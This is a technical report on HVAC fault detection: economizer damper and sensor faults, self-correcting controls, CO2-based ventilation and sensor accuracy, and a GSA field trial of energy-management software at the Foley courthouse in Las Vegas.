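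The mixed-air temperature is also the hardest of the three to measure, because the two air streams can flow side by side without blending. Fernandez and colleagues used a sensor strung back and forth across the mixing box to average the temperature over its area. A single probe in the wrong place could easily be off by more than the 1 °C assumed here.

A working damper may also deliver an outdoor-air fraction quite different from its command. When the researchers stepped the command on their test unit from 0 to 100 and back, about 10% of the air leaked past whichever damper was closed, so the fraction ran from about 10% to 90%. A command of 25 gave about 16% outdoor air. Above a command of 20, the curve was roughly a straight line, which would put a command of 60 at about 50%, but a later test at 60 gave 41%. Measured fractions should therefore be compared with the unit's own curve, recorded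 when the damper is known to work, and even then with an allowance of perhaps 10 points.

### Controls that test and correct themselves

The outdoor-air fraction can indicate a fault without identifying its cause. In one of the laboratory tests, the return-air thermometer read 4.4 °C too high, which raised the calculated fraction to 53% when it should have been about 30%, even though the damper was working properly. Fernandez and colleagues developed self-correcting controls to distinguish sensor faults like this from damper faults and, where possible, correct them without a technician.

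The software starts with passive detection, which uses ordinary readings and doesn't change how the equipment runs. Every five minutes it checks whether the mixed-air temperature is between the return and outdoor temperatures, as it must be if the thermometers are right. It also compares the outdoor-air fraction with the value expected at the damper's minimum position. The allowed range widens as indoor and outdoor temperatures get closer, to account for the error described above.

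If either check fails, the software starts an active test. It suspends normal control, commands the outdoor damper fully shut, waits for the temperatures to settle and compares the mixed-air temperature with the return-air temperature. It then commands the damper fully open and compares the mixed-air temperature with the outdoor-air temperature. If the damper seals properly, the two temperatures should match in each position. The results isolate the fault as follows.

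| Damper shut: mixed air matches return air | Damper open: mixed air matches outdoor air | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | Outdoor-air thermometer is wrong |
| No | Yes | Return-air thermometer is wrong |
| No | No | Mixed-air thermometer is wrong |
| Yes | Yes | Thermometers agree, so the minimum damper setting is wrong |

The software corrects a thermometer by estimating its bias against one of the others and subtracting it before the controller uses the reading. It corrects a damper setting by trying a new command, calculating the outdoor-air fraction, and halving the remaining range of commands until the fraction is close enough to the target. In one test, the target was 30% outdoor air and the command started at 20. The software tried 60, 40, 30 and then 35, which gave 30%.

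These repairs only change numbers. Software cannot tighten a clamp or straighten a bent linkage, so for a stuck damper the design only detects the fault and alerts the operator. Some dampers don't move simply because somebody left them under manual control. *Self-Correcting HVAC Controls* (Fernandez, Brambley and Katipamula, 2009), a companion report on the algorithms, includes a correction for overrides that last too long.

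### What the laboratory tests found

The researchers tested the software on a commercial air handler in late autumn. They kept the real sensors and dampers in good order and imposed the faults in software. A 16-hour run without a fault produced no false alarms.

The software missed the fault in six of 13 runs with a biased thermometer. It detected a fault in the other seven, but in two of those it attributed the fault to the mixed-air thermometer when the return-air one was biased. In the remaining five, it identified the correct thermometer, and its corrections were within 0.8 °C of the true bias.

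All three runs with a biased outdoor-air thermometer were among the misses, even though the bias was 4.4 °C. The error formulas above explain the misses, since at an outdoor-air fraction of 30%, an outdoor-air error has less than a third of the effect of the same error in the mixed air. With a tolerance of 1.1 °C on each thermometer, Fernandez and colleagues put the smallest detectable bias at roughly 2 to 3 °C for the mixed-air thermometer, slightly more for the return-air one, and 4 to 8 °C for the outdoor-air one.

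Four more runs began with a wrong setting for the damper's minimum position, and the software corrected the setting in two of them. It missed the error when the command was 50, which let in 35% to 40% outdoor air instead of 30%. When the command was 20, it detected the shortage of outdoor air but attributed it to a faulty mixed-air thermometer and adjusted an accurate reading by 2.9 °C. It diagnosed the same fault correctly with a tolerance of 1.7 °C instead of 1.1 °C.

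The wrong diagnoses came largely from leakage. If outdoor air leaking through a shut damper makes up 10% of the mixed air, and is 15 °C colder than the return air, the mixture is 1.5 °C colder than the return air, and the software diagnoses a faulty thermometer. Cold weather makes a fault easier to detect, but with these rules it also makes the cause harder to identify. The researchers recommend including the measured leakage in the rules, which should help because leakage is easy to measure on a unit that is working properly.

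Fernandez and colleagues did not test a stuck damper, and the four conclusions in the table hold only if the damper moves. If it is stuck shut, the mixed-air temperature matches the return air but not the outdoor air, which is also the result for a bad outdoor-air thermometer. A damper stuck fully open looks like a bad return-air thermometer, and one stuck halfway looks like a bad mixed-air thermometer. The software needs a separate check, and an obvious one is whether the mixed-air temperature changes when the damper is commanded from one end position to the other, provided that indoor and outdoor air differ enough for a change to show. The full set of algorithms covers stuck dampers, but they list these among the faults still to be tested, along with the risk that stuck dampers might set off false reports of other faults.

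A wrong correction is worse than a wrong alarm because it changes the number that the controller and every other program will use from then on. The researchers warn that such errors "could cause more harm than good". A cautious owner could keep the active test, which is the valuable part, and have a person approve any correction. The test disrupts ventilation, so night is the natural time to run it. The run with the biased return-air thermometer took about an hour, and for part of that time the unit drew in either far too much outdoor air or almost none.

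### What a stuck damper does to a room

*Fault Dataset Development for VAV Terminal Units* (Jung, Yoon and Im, 2024) reports measurements of what happens when a different type of damper, in the terminal boxes that feed each room, does not move. The experiments took place in a test building at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, where equipment in the unoccupied rooms gives off heat and moisture as people would. The researchers held one room's damper at a fixed opening for a day at a time and recorded conditions every minute. These are the daily results for a room in December 2023.

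| Damper | Outdoor average, °C | Airflow, litres per second | Reheat energy, kWh | Room average, °C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Working normally | 4.8 | 146 | 8.6 | 21.8 |
| Stuck at 0% | 13.3 | 11 | 0.2 | 21.3 |
| Stuck at 20% | 1.9 | 31 | 0.2 | 22.1 |
| Stuck at 40% | 3.9 | 130 | 7.2 | 22.2 |
| Stuck at 60% | 9.3 | 202 | 29.3 | 20.9 |
| Stuck at 80% | 3.6 | 250 | 23.5 | 20.9 |
| Stuck at 100% | 10.5 | 266 | 37.8 | 21.1 |

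With the damper shut, the room received 92% less air and was only half a degree cooler on average. That day was much milder than the normal one, which must have helped keep the room warm. The day with the damper at 20% is better evidence because it was colder than the normal day and about as sunny. The room got 79% less air and was slightly warmer than usual, while its reheat energy fell by 98%. The duct supplies air at about 13 °C, so a room that receives little of it needs little reheating.

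Judged by temperature and energy, this fault looked like an improvement. Only the airflow revealed it, and the occupants of a real room would have had much less fresh air. Jung and colleagues expect the air in such a room to grow stale, but they did not record carbon dioxide or any other measure of air quality.

With the damper fully open, the system used more than four times the normal reheat energy, even though the day was warmer, and the room was still slightly cooler. The size of the increase is uncertain because each damper position was tested on only one day and the weather varied. For instance, the system used more reheat with the damper 60% open than with it 80% open, probably because the day of the 60% test was overcast.

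How the researchers created the fault also limits what a fault detector can learn from the data. They used the BAS to override the damper command, so the damper moved to the position set by the override and stayed there. A detector trained on this data could learn to recognise a position that never changes. That detector would miss a slipped linkage, because the recorded position would keep changing.

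### How common the faults are

On-site inspections find many economizers that don't work. Energy Code Ace summarises a survey for California's Public Interest Energy Research programme in which 64% of the economizers on packaged rooftop units were not operating correctly. It also gives a figure of 38% for stuck or inoperable dampers, but doesn't specify whether that is a share of all the economizers or only of the failed ones. If it is a share of the failed ones, about 24% of all the economizers had a bad damper. *Performance of Small Commercial Rooftop Units*, by Jacobs, Higgins and Shwom, also lists failed economizers among the main findings from small commercial units, along with ventilation that in some cases fell short of occupants' needs or building standards.

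New units have this problem too. *Code Readiness RTU/Economizer Analysis and Field Assessment*, published by ETCC, a coordinating body for California's energy utilities, covers newly installed rooftop units. Only three of the 26 systems tested had the installation and programming needed to deliver the expected economizer cooling. Of the units with an economizer, 77% had a working damper that could adjust its position, and 23% did not. The 23% is close to the lower reading of the older survey, though 26 systems are too few to make much of the agreement.

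California requires a functional test to show that a new economizer cools with outdoor air. According to Energy Code Ace, units with factory-installed economizers certified by the manufacturer are exempt from the on-site test. The exemption saves money but seems unwise, because ETCC attributes the faults it found to poor installation, and a factory certificate can't cover work done later on the roof.

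The best numbers for larger buildings come from fault-detection software. Crowe, Chen and colleagues collected reports from six software providers and one large owner for *Empirical Analysis of the Prevalence of HVAC Faults in Commercial Buildings* (2023). The reports covered 3,660 air-handling units and 53,865 terminal boxes in 317 buildings. On an average day, the software reported at least one fault of any kind on 40% of the air handlers and 30% of the terminal boxes. The average building had 245 reported faults a month.

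Economizers accounted for 18 of the fault types. Six of these were common, appearing at least once on 20% or more of the air handlers. Five were persistent, meaning the software reported them on at least 20% of days on the affected units. Only one was both common and persistent. It concerned the control sequence, the programmed logic that decides when to use outdoor air, so a survey that looked only for seized blades would miss it.

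These figures count reports, and one fault can produce more than one report. *What We Learned From Analyzing 18 Million Rows of Commercial Buildings’ HVAC* (Crowe, Chen and colleagues, 2022), an earlier paper on the same data, points out that one outdoor damper stuck open can appear as both an economizer fault and a mixed-air temperature fault. Early results from site visits suggest that the reports are generally accurate. But owners who pay for fault-detection software may maintain their buildings better than most, so the typical building may have more faults than these figures suggest.

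The software also misses some faults. On hot days it may not report a damper that is stuck shut, because shut is then the right position, and the fault becomes visible only when the weather cools. Crowe and colleagues suggest that missed faults are probably not a major practical problem, since the software reports so many others. This reasoning is weak, because we can't learn anything from a long list of detected faults about those that leave no trace in the data. A slipped linkage can leave no trace if the only position reading comes from the motor and the mixed-air thermometer is missing or badly placed.

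## Ventilation controlled by carbon dioxide readings

If an outdoor-air damper stays shut while people are in a room, the carbon dioxide they exhale builds up, even when every temperature is normal. A carbon dioxide sensor can therefore show whether outdoor air is reaching the occupants. Many buildings also use its readings to control the supply of outdoor air, a method called demand-controlled ventilation. The controller opens the damper further when carbon dioxide rises above a setpoint and closes it towards a minimum as people leave.

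Buildings control ventilation by carbon dioxide readings to save energy. Without this control, a meeting room has to receive enough outdoor air for full occupancy all day, and the building has to heat or cool that air even when the room is nearly empty. *CO2 Monitoring for Demand Controlled Ventilation in Commercial Buildings* (Fisk, Sullivan and colleagues, 2010) cites modelling in which demand-controlled ventilation saved up to 20% of cooling energy. According to ASHRAE's *Position Document on Indoor Carbon Dioxide* (2025), some energy standards now require it.

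### From a concentration to an airflow

The outcome here is the outdoor air that each person gets, and carbon dioxide is a proxy for it. Suppose each person in a room exhales *G* litres of carbon dioxide a second and receives *V* litres of outdoor air a second, while the same volume of room air leaves. The incoming air brings in *V* × *C*(out) of the gas, where *C*(out) is the outdoor concentration, and the outgoing air removes *V* × *C*(in). Once the indoor concentration is steady, the difference between the two equals what the person exhales, so

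*V* = *G* / (*C*(in) − *C*(out))

The formula uses concentrations as fractions, so 1,000 parts per million (ppm) is 0.001. Fisk and colleagues equate an office level of 700 ppm above outdoors with ventilation of about 7.5 litres a second per person, which makes *G* roughly 0.0052 litres a second. With 420 ppm outdoors and a setpoint of 1,000 ppm, each person gets 0.0052 / 0.00058, or about 9.0 litres a second.

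If the sensor reads 200 ppm low, the control loop compensates as it does for a biased thermometer, and the damper settles where the display shows 1,000 ppm but the true level is 1,200 ppm. Each person then gets 0.0052 / 0.00078, or about 6.7 litres of air a second, which is a quarter less than intended.

| Sensor error, ppm | Display, ppm | True level, ppm | Outdoor air per person, litres a second | Change |
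|---|---|---|---|---|
| −300 | 1,000 | 1,300 | 5.9 | −34% |
| −200 | 1,000 | 1,200 | 6.7 | −26% |
| −75 | 1,000 | 1,075 | 7.9 | −11% |
| 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 9.0 | none |
| +75 | 1,000 | 925 | 10.3 | +15% |
| +200 | 1,000 | 800 | 13.7 | +53% |
| +300 | 1,000 | 700 | 18.6 | +107% |

The extra air supplied where a sensor reads high wastes energy and doesn't make up for the shortage in rooms where a sensor reads low. If half the sensors in a building read 200 ppm high and half read 200 ppm low, the average air supply is above the target, but half the rooms get a quarter less air than the target.

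The equation also depends on the outdoor carbon dioxide level, which most systems don't measure. ASHRAE gives a global figure of 426 ppm for 2024, rising by roughly 2.5 ppm a year, and notes that levels in some city locations can briefly approach or exceed 600 ppm. If the air at a building's intake contains 500 ppm, holding the indoor level at 1,000 ppm takes 10.4 litres of outdoor air a second per person instead of 9.0.

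Estimating ventilation with the equation also requires waiting for the indoor carbon dioxide level to settle. If a room starts at the outdoor level and gets one full change of air an hour, the gap between the indoor and outdoor levels reaches only 63% of its final size in the first hour. A calculation at that point would overestimate the outdoor air flow by 58%.

### How accurate installed sensors are

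Fisk and colleagues, at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, tested 208 carbon dioxide sensors in 34 commercial buildings in California. All were infrared sensors, which shine a lamp through a small cell of air and measure how much of the light the carbon dioxide absorbs. The researchers were able to test 90 of the sensors with bags of gas at five known concentrations. For the other 118, they placed a calibrated instrument beside the sensor and compared the two readings at the building's current carbon dioxide level, usually below 500 ppm.

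With test gas at 1,010 ppm, the average error was only −9 ppm because high and low readings balanced, but the average size of the error, ignoring its sign, was 138 ppm. California's energy code required manufacturers to certify that a sensor would stay within 75 ppm for five years, and 40% of the sensors were outside that limit. The error exceeded 200 ppm in 19% of them and 300 ppm in 13%. Individual results in the appendix show that nine of the 90 sensors read more than 200 ppm low. At a setpoint near 1,000 ppm, about one sensor in ten would have caused the controller to cut the outdoor air by a quarter or more.

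Accuracy varied considerably by manufacturer. At 1,010 ppm, the average absolute error was about 70 ppm for the two manufacturers with the most sensors in the test, and 281 ppm for the one with the third most. The simplest design, with one lamp and one wavelength of light, was more accurate than designs with a second lamp or wavelength, although manufacturers add these to correct for drift.

A sensor's age was a poor predictor of its error. In the test-gas results, sensors up to a year old had an average error of 204 ppm at 1,010 ppm, compared with 88 ppm for those between three and a half and seven years old. But six of the 26 newest sensors came from one building, where the errors ranged from 284 to 1,146 ppm. Without those six, the average for new sensors falls to 99 ppm. In the larger set of readings near 500 ppm, the average error rose with age, from 80 ppm in the first year to 244 ppm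 after five to seven years. Fisk and colleagues conclude that replacing sensors every few years would not solve the problem, which is reasonable given how inaccurate some new sensors were, but the data don't show that sensors stay accurate as they age.

In most buildings, the sensors were all the same model and installed at about the same time, so the study can't fully separate the effects of maker, age and building. The test equipment may also have been faulty. In one building, all 15 sensors read 105 to 201 ppm too low with the 760 ppm gas but were nearly right at 510 and 1,010 ppm. One bad bag of gas would explain this at least as well as 15 identical sensor faults. Without that building, the share of sensors with errors above 75 ppm at 760 ppm falls from 47% to about 36%, so the results at 1,010 ppm are safer to quote.

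None of the facility managers reported recalibrating a sensor after installation. The researchers took nine of the worst sensors back to the laboratory and found that the output of four, which had still been in service, barely changed with the carbon dioxide level. A controller that relies on a sensor stuck at 600 ppm keeps the damper at its minimum however many people enter, and never records a level above its setpoint.

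The errors arose mainly in the sensors rather than in the BAS. The researchers could compare the sensor's own display with the BAS screen for 38 sensors. The readings differed by an average of 10 ppm, excluding two sensors in one building. For those two, the average difference was 290 ppm, and in at least one case the BAS was showing data from the wrong sensor.

Even an accurate sensor measures the air at only one point. In six meeting rooms, Fisk and colleagues found that average carbon dioxide levels at different places on the walls differed by 43 to 242 ppm during a meeting. Exhaled breath contains around 50,000 ppm, so a sensor behind someone's chair can read far higher than one across the room. Readings at the grille where air leaves the room were within 5% of the wall average in four of seven sets of measurements, and the researchers tentatively prefer that location.

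Using the same sensor to measure indoor and outdoor carbon dioxide can cancel a constant bias. In two buildings, researchers tested systems that pump air from many rooms and from outdoors to a shared sensor. The readings in one building were about 110 ppm too high everywhere, so the error cancelled when the controller subtracted the outdoor level from the indoor one. The manufacturer put the installed cost at $1,500 to $2,500 per location, and Fisk and colleagues give $617 as one estimate for an ordinary sensor.

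*Demand Controlled Ventilation and Classroom Ventilation* (Fisk, Mendell and colleagues, 2012), a later summary of the laboratory's work, concludes that the usual single-location sensors often have large errors and will fail to control ventilation effectively. That conclusion is too broad for sensors from the better manufacturers, whose typical error of 70 ppm would change the airflow by 10% to 15%. The sensors in the field study are also more than 15 years old. But ASHRAE's 2025 document still lists sensor performance among the subjects that need research, so a buyer can't safely assume that the problem has gone away.

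### Sensors that recalibrate themselves

Many sensors correct their own drift by automatic baseline calibration. The method relies on buildings emptying at night or at weekends, when carbon dioxide should fall to the outdoor level of about 400 ppm. The sensor's software records the lowest reading over several days, treats it as outdoor air, and gradually shifts later readings to bring that minimum to 400 ppm. For one such sensor, Vector Controls (2017) gives an interval of seven days and a maximum correction of about 30 ppm a week. Senseair, the Swedish company that developed the method, tells customers they can mount a sensor and forget it for 15 years.

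The method works well in a building that empties regularly. Because it treats the outdoor level as 400 ppm, a reading of 1,000 ppm always means about 600 ppm above outdoors, even as the actual outdoor level slowly rises. This is useful because the airflow equation needs the difference between the indoor and outdoor levels.

The method fails where people are always present. CO2Meter's *CO2 sensor calibration*, a vendor's guide, gives the example of an office staffed around the clock. If the true level never falls below *m*, the software gradually moves the sensor to a bias of

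*b* = 400 − *m*

In an office where the carbon dioxide level never falls below 600 ppm, an accurate sensor will eventually read 200 ppm low. At 30 ppm a week, this takes about seven weeks. The occupants then get a quarter less outdoor air than intended, as in the earlier example, even though no part of the sensor has failed.

Buildings that close at night can have the same problem if their fans stop when people leave. Suppose a room is at 1,000 ppm at closing time and leaks enough to replace a tenth of its air each hour. After twelve hours it is still at about 595 ppm. An empty weekend would clear it, but a shop or library that opens seven days a week may never reach the outdoor level. Processing Magazine's *Calibration options and differential measures* recommends programmed purges with outdoor air while the building is empty. Where that is impractical, Sentera, another vendor, suggests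 opening a window until the room reaches the outdoor level, then switching the correction on for a few hours.

A sensor's return to 400 ppm every weekend in the BAS history is also no evidence that it is accurate, because automatic calibration moves the lowest reading to 400 ppm whatever the true level is. An operator can test the sensor by comparing it with a calibrated portable instrument placed beside it, preferably while the room is occupied and the level is near the setpoint.

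Field results for self-calibrating sensors are mixed. In tests by Fisk and colleagues, sensors advertised as self-calibrating had an average error of 53 ppm at 1,010 ppm, compared with 250 ppm for the rest, but the difference was no longer statistically significant after the researchers accounted for manufacturer and design. Two self-calibrating sensors read more than 800 ppm too high in one building but were much more accurate after 11 days in a laboratory room at the outdoor carbon dioxide level. Fisk and colleagues suggest that carbon dioxide in the building may never have fallen to that level, or that the BAS may have processed the signal incorrectly. The second explanation seems more likely, because constant occupancy should make a self-calibrating sensor read too low.

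### New equipment in California classrooms

Chan, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Ventilation rates in California classrooms*, used carbon dioxide readings to check ventilation independently of the control system. They studied 104 classrooms in 11 schools, all with heating and cooling units less than about three years old. They found most of the schools through a state programme that subsidised upgrades whose expected savings justified the investment.

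The researchers put their own sensor in each classroom for about four weeks and recorded its readings every three minutes on a separate logger. They checked the sensors against a laboratory analyser before and after this period. In 53 such comparisons, the response at 1,000 ppm had changed by an average of only 12 ppm.

For each school day, they put the highest 15-minute average into the equation above, using 400 ppm for the outdoor level and a value of *G* based on the pupils' age. California requires at least 7 litres of outdoor air a second per person in classrooms. Of the 94 classrooms with usable data, only around 15% met this requirement on a typical day, and the average was 5.2 litres a second per person.

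Inspections found at least one problem in 53 of the 104 classrooms:

- Sixteen had unsuitable or badly installed equipment. In three, nobody had connected the wires that power and control the outdoor-air damper. Seven had economizers with wiring or settings that kept them shut. Six had a type of damper meant for spaces with few people, and these let in an average of 17 litres a second for the whole room, when 30 pupils and a teacher need about 220.
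- In 22, the fan was on "auto", so it ran only when the room needed heating or cooling. On a mild day, the thermostat could be satisfied for hours while no fresh air came in.
- In 34, the filter was missing, inaccessible or due for replacement.

Some classrooms had more than one of these problems. Staff had mostly not noticed the poor ventilation. As with the stuck damper at Oak Ridge, temperature and energy readings might not have revealed it, and an upgrade programme that measured only energy use could have counted the inadequate ventilation as an energy saving.

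Ventilation averaged only 6.1 litres a second per person even in classrooms where the inspectors saw no problem. It was lowest, at 3.5, in classrooms where they found only a filter problem, and Chan and colleagues suspect that some of these had other faults the inspectors missed.

In 21 classrooms, the researchers also measured outdoor airflow directly with a flow hood, an instrument that fits over an air opening. In the four classrooms without an identified equipment or control fault, the hood and the carbon dioxide method agreed to within about 10%. In the other 17, the hood measured an average of 73 litres a second per room, while the carbon dioxide method gave 137. The researchers attribute the difference to air that came in through doors and gaps in the building. Carbon dioxide readings reflect outdoor air from every route, so a school that wants to find a broken damper also needs the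 hood, which measures only what the equipment supplies.

The estimates are approximate because the researchers didn't record attendance, and carbon dioxide may not have levelled off before the peak reading, which would make the ventilation look better than it was. The sensors in the first two schools also couldn't read above 2,000 ppm. Eight of the 18 classrooms there exceeded that limit for between 17% and 69% of school hours, so the worst rooms in the study look better in the results than they were. Eleven schools are too few to represent California, but the method alone is unlikely to explain such a large shortfall.

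Twenty-five of the classrooms had demand-controlled ventilation. The inspectors found no obvious hardware faults in these, and the 21 with usable data averaged 783 ppm of carbon dioxide. Chan and colleagues take this as a sign that the controls worked as intended and describe the ventilation as adequate. But they also estimate that these rooms received an average of 5.4 litres a second per person, below the required 7.

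This is partly because the 783 ppm includes times when few pupils were in the room, while the airflow estimate uses the daily peak. Younger children also produce less carbon dioxide, which may contribute. The researchers' values for *G* run from 0.0025 litres a second before kindergarten to 0.0057 in the final year of school. At a steady 1,000 ppm, with 400 ppm outdoors, the youngest children would get 4.2 litres of outdoor air a second each and the oldest pupils 9.5. Small children can therefore get much less air than the code requires even when the sensor is accurate and carbon dioxide never exceeds the setpoint.

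### When the reading is right but the proxy is wrong

The children's case is a proxy error. The sensor measures carbon dioxide correctly, but carbon dioxide doesn't relate to the outcome the way the designer assumed, so a better sensor can't fix the error.

The familiar limit of 1,000 ppm contributes to the mistake. ASHRAE traces the figure to Max von Pettenkofer, a nineteenth-century German scientist who used it as a marker of stale air and did not believe carbon dioxide itself caused the harm. Later research linked ventilation rates to body odour, and 1,000 ppm corresponds to about 8 litres of outdoor air per second per person. ASHRAE's ventilation standard included the limit in 1989 but later dropped it because so many people misinterpreted it. The ventilation required by the current standard would result in about 1,000 ppm in an office and more than 2,500 ppm in a conference room, so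 no single limit suits every building.

Pollutants that people don't emit are a more serious problem. Suppose the furniture and flooring in a room give off formaldehyde at a constant rate. The concentration this adds to the indoor air is that rate divided by the total flow of outdoor air. In the earlier example, the controller needs about 270 litres a second to hold carbon dioxide at 1,000 ppm with 30 people present. If 25 of them leave, it can hold the same level with 45 litres a second, and the added formaldehyde rises to six times its former concentration while the carbon dioxide reading stays the same. Designers can limit this rise by setting a minimum flow based on floor area, which the damper must supply however few people are in the room.

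When outdoor air is polluted, more ventilation can make indoor air worse. On a smoky day, a controller that opens the damper because a room is full also brings in more smoke. Carbon dioxide readings won't show whether a filter is removing the smoke particles, because the filter doesn't remove carbon dioxide.

Carbon dioxide readings are no longer a reliable guide to ventilation when a device removes the gas from the room air. If the device captures half the carbon dioxide that occupants exhale, the controller can hold 1,000 ppm with half the outdoor air, or about 4.5 litres a second per person. The reading stays on target while body odours and other pollutants that the device doesn't remove build up. ASHRAE warns that ventilation controlled by carbon dioxide will not work as intended alongside such devices.

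There are still strong reasons to use carbon dioxide as a proxy for ventilation. People exhale it, so no tracer gas has to be released, the sensors are fairly cheap, and the readings follow changes in occupancy that a fixed schedule would miss. In an occupied building, less outdoor air raises both carbon dioxide and other pollutants from indoor sources. Chan and colleagues cite a review in which eight of 11 studies linked better ventilation or lower carbon dioxide to at least some measures of pupils' performance, and four of five linked it to fewer absences. These results could hold even if carbon dioxide itself is harmless at such levels. ASHRAE considers the evidence for direct harm inconsistent and thinks high readings in buildings mostly indicate poor ventilation.

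Few sensors at the same price detect a shortage of outdoor air as well as carbon dioxide sensors do, but their readings are much weaker evidence that the air is clean. A building with new flooring also needs formaldehyde measurements, and one beside a busy road needs particle measurements.

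## A courthouse run by energy-management AI

A controller that tracks only carbon dioxide can meet its target while other pollutants build up. Supervisory software can fail in the same way across a whole building if its objective leaves out something the occupants need. The US General Services Administration (GSA), which manages federal offices and courthouses, tested such software at the Foley Federal Building and US Courthouse in Las Vegas. GSA reported in September 2026 that the building used 4.3% less energy and that the operators eventually asked to have the software disabled.

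Nantum AI supplied the software, and the National Laboratory of the Rockies evaluated it. The findings condense a longer report, *Field Evaluation of a Grid-Interactive Efficient Building Software Solution*, by Sean Pachuta and Alicen Kandt of the laboratory and Scott Schuetter of Slipstream. A GSA summary sheet gives the site as the Lloyd D. George Courthouse, another building in the same city. This appears to be a mistake, because the findings and GSA's earlier documents all name Foley.

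### What the software predicted and changed

Utilities often charge large buildings both for the energy they use and for the highest power they draw in a month. A courthouse in Austin, Texas, was charged 5.4 cents per kilowatt-hour and $14.64 per kilowatt of peak demand, according to *Field Validation of a Building Operating System Platform* (Pachuta, Dean and colleagues, 2022), a report on an earlier trial of the same software. One hot afternoon can therefore add hundreds of dollars to a bill. Utilities also reward customers who cut their load for a few hours when the grid is under strain, which is called demand response.

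At Foley, the software read the BAS, the electricity meters, weather data and sensors that counted people at the entrances. It used machine learning to predict the day's peak demand from these data. The response was a fixed sequence of steps that the project team agreed on and the vendor programmed into the BAS, with no machine learning involved.

| Step | Change | When the software used it |
|---|---|---|
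| Before the event | Cool the building in advance | Daily peaks and utility events |
| Stages 1 and 2 | Raise the supply-air temperature setpoint | Daily peaks and utility events |
| Stages 3 to 5 | Lower the duct-pressure setpoint, which slows the fans | Daily peaks and utility events |
| Three further stages | Raise the chilled-water setpoint | Utility events only |

The order of the stages stayed the same throughout the trial, though the setpoints needed continual adjustment. An event ended when the load had fallen by the target amount. GSA's description of the sequence specifies no room temperature or humidity limit that would stop an event, although operators could limit the duct pressure and switch off demand management.

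Outside these events, the software also used the entrance counts to help determine when to start and stop the air-handling units and when to lower the duct pressure as people left.

### How the stages affect a room

The first two stages make each litre of supply air less effective at cooling. Suppose a room is at 24 °C and the supply air warms from 13 °C to 16 °C. The supply air is now 8 degrees colder than the room instead of 11, so the room needs 38% more air for the same cooling, and the damper in its terminal box opens further.

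Stages 3 to 5 then reduce the pressure that pushes air through the boxes. The flow through a fixed opening varies roughly with the square root of the pressure, so at half the pressure a fully open box delivers 29% less air. The most cooling the room can get is then

0.71 × 8/11 = 0.52

or about half of what it could get before. Fan power is roughly proportional to flow times pressure, so it falls by about 65%, which is why lowering the pressure is attractive. These numbers are illustrative, because GSA's findings don't give the setpoints.

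A box that was half open can compensate by opening further, so a lightly used office may be unaffected. The box serving a crowded courtroom or a room at the far end of the duct has less room to open further. The average room temperature could look acceptable while a few rooms become uncomfortable.

Moisture behaves much like carbon dioxide. People add water vapour to the room, and the supply air carries it away, so the steady difference in moisture between room air and supply air is

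moisture added by people / airflow

With 29% less air, this difference grows by 41%. Because the chilled water and supply air are warmer, the cooling coil also removes less moisture.

Something similar happened early in the Foley trial. The duct-pressure setpoint was too low, so less air reached the rooms. Occupants complained that the rooms felt muggy, and somebody had to override the software. GSA reports that the team had resolved this problem by the end of the study, but complaints about temperature contributed to the operators' final request.

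### The favourable results and the rest

| Favourable result | What else happened |
|---|---|
| Whole-building energy use fell by 4.3% (electricity by 4.2%, gas by 5%) | The comparison was with 2021, during the pandemic |
| All three simulated utility events ran, with an average load reduction of 8% | The real events had moved to a later time of day |
| The software responded on 75% of peak days | Too little usable data remained to estimate the savings |
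| Operators liked the start-up times and the displays of past data | Hot and cold calls increased, and the operators asked for the software to be disabled |

The energy saving was fairly small in absolute terms because Foley was already efficient. Its energy intensity and floor area imply annual use of about 1,760 megawatt-hours, so the 4.3% saving was about 76 megawatt-hours. That would be worth about $8,300 a year at 11 cents per kilowatt-hour, the average GSA electricity price given in the earlier trial. The software subscription in that trial cost 10 cents per square foot, which would be $20,900 at Foley. At those prices, energy savings alone would not have covered the subscription, though prices may have changed and lower peaks would save more.

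During simulated utility events, the load fell by 0.14 watts per square foot, or about 29 kilowatts for the building. The team ran the simulations between 3 and 5 pm on weekdays, when the utility used to hold its events. The utility had recently moved them to after 5 pm, when the courthouse was emptying and its equipment was winding down. The 8% reduction therefore shows that the sequence can reduce the load, but it is a poor estimate of how much the load would fall during the utility's current event hours.

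The 8% also depends on an estimate of what the load would have been without the event, and the findings include no range for any of the three results. *Quantifying the Value of Grid-Interactive Efficient Buildings through Field Study*, a paper on trials of this kind of software, notes that methods for measuring effects on peak load are much less settled than those for annual energy. Pre-cooling adds to the difficulty because it uses electricity before the event begins, which a comparison of the event hours alone leaves out.

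### How much anyone knows about comfort

HSToday's *GSA's Proving Ground Program Selects Grid-Interactive Efficient Building Solutions for Evaluation* describes software that was meant to reduce or shift as much load as possible "while maintaining occupant comfort". But the evaluation's three primary objectives were energy efficiency, demand response and control of the daily peak, and comfort appears in the results only because it became a problem.

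GSA reports that temperatures drifted too far from comfortable levels, that humidity was a problem and that operators received more calls about rooms being too hot or too cold. The findings include no temperatures, humidity readings, call counts or occupant survey. The remark about temperature suggests that somebody looked at readings, but we can't tell from it whether rooms were one degree too warm for an hour or four degrees too warm all afternoon.

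The increase in calls is also hard to interpret without knowing how many people were in the building. A courthouse that fills up again after a pandemic would probably get more complaints under any controller. But the complaints about mugginess coincided with a known shortage of air, and the building's operators asked for the software to be turned off. GSA describes them as an engaged team, and they had found parts of the software useful, so it would be wrong to dismiss their request as reluctance to try something new.

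The complaints at least came from outside the software's own data. Load reduction, the share of events carried out and prediction accuracy could all have looked good on the day the operators asked to have the software disabled.

### Who held the measurements

GSA names the national laboratory as evaluator, which is better than having a vendor evaluate its own product. The findings don't identify who exported the readings, stored them or decided which days to exclude. A note at the end credits Nantum AI with measurement and verification technology at the site, which could mean the vendor supplied the measuring system.

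But GSA's *EMIS with Automated System Optimization* (2022), a brief on the earlier trial, ends with the same note about Prescriptive Data, which then sold the software. The whole-building readings in that trial came from GSA's own meters, so the note may simply identify the maker of the product under test.

The energy result at Foley probably comes from GSA's meters and the laboratory's analysis, which would make it reasonably independent of the vendor. The evidence on comfort is much weaker because the room temperatures probably came from the BAS, the same system the software was adjusting. If so, any fault in its thermometers would have affected both the software's adjustments and the comfort data.

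### How a saving is calculated

Energy savings are the baseline model's estimate of energy use minus the metered use. Evaluators fit the model to data from an earlier period, usually with outdoor temperature as an input, and apply it to the weather of the period being evaluated.

Small errors in the baseline matter because the saving is a small difference between two large numbers. Suppose the meter records 957 units and the baseline model gives 1,000, a saving of 4.3%. The saving would be 2.3% if the right baseline was 980 and 6.2% if it was 1,020, so a 2% change in the baseline alters the saving by almost half.

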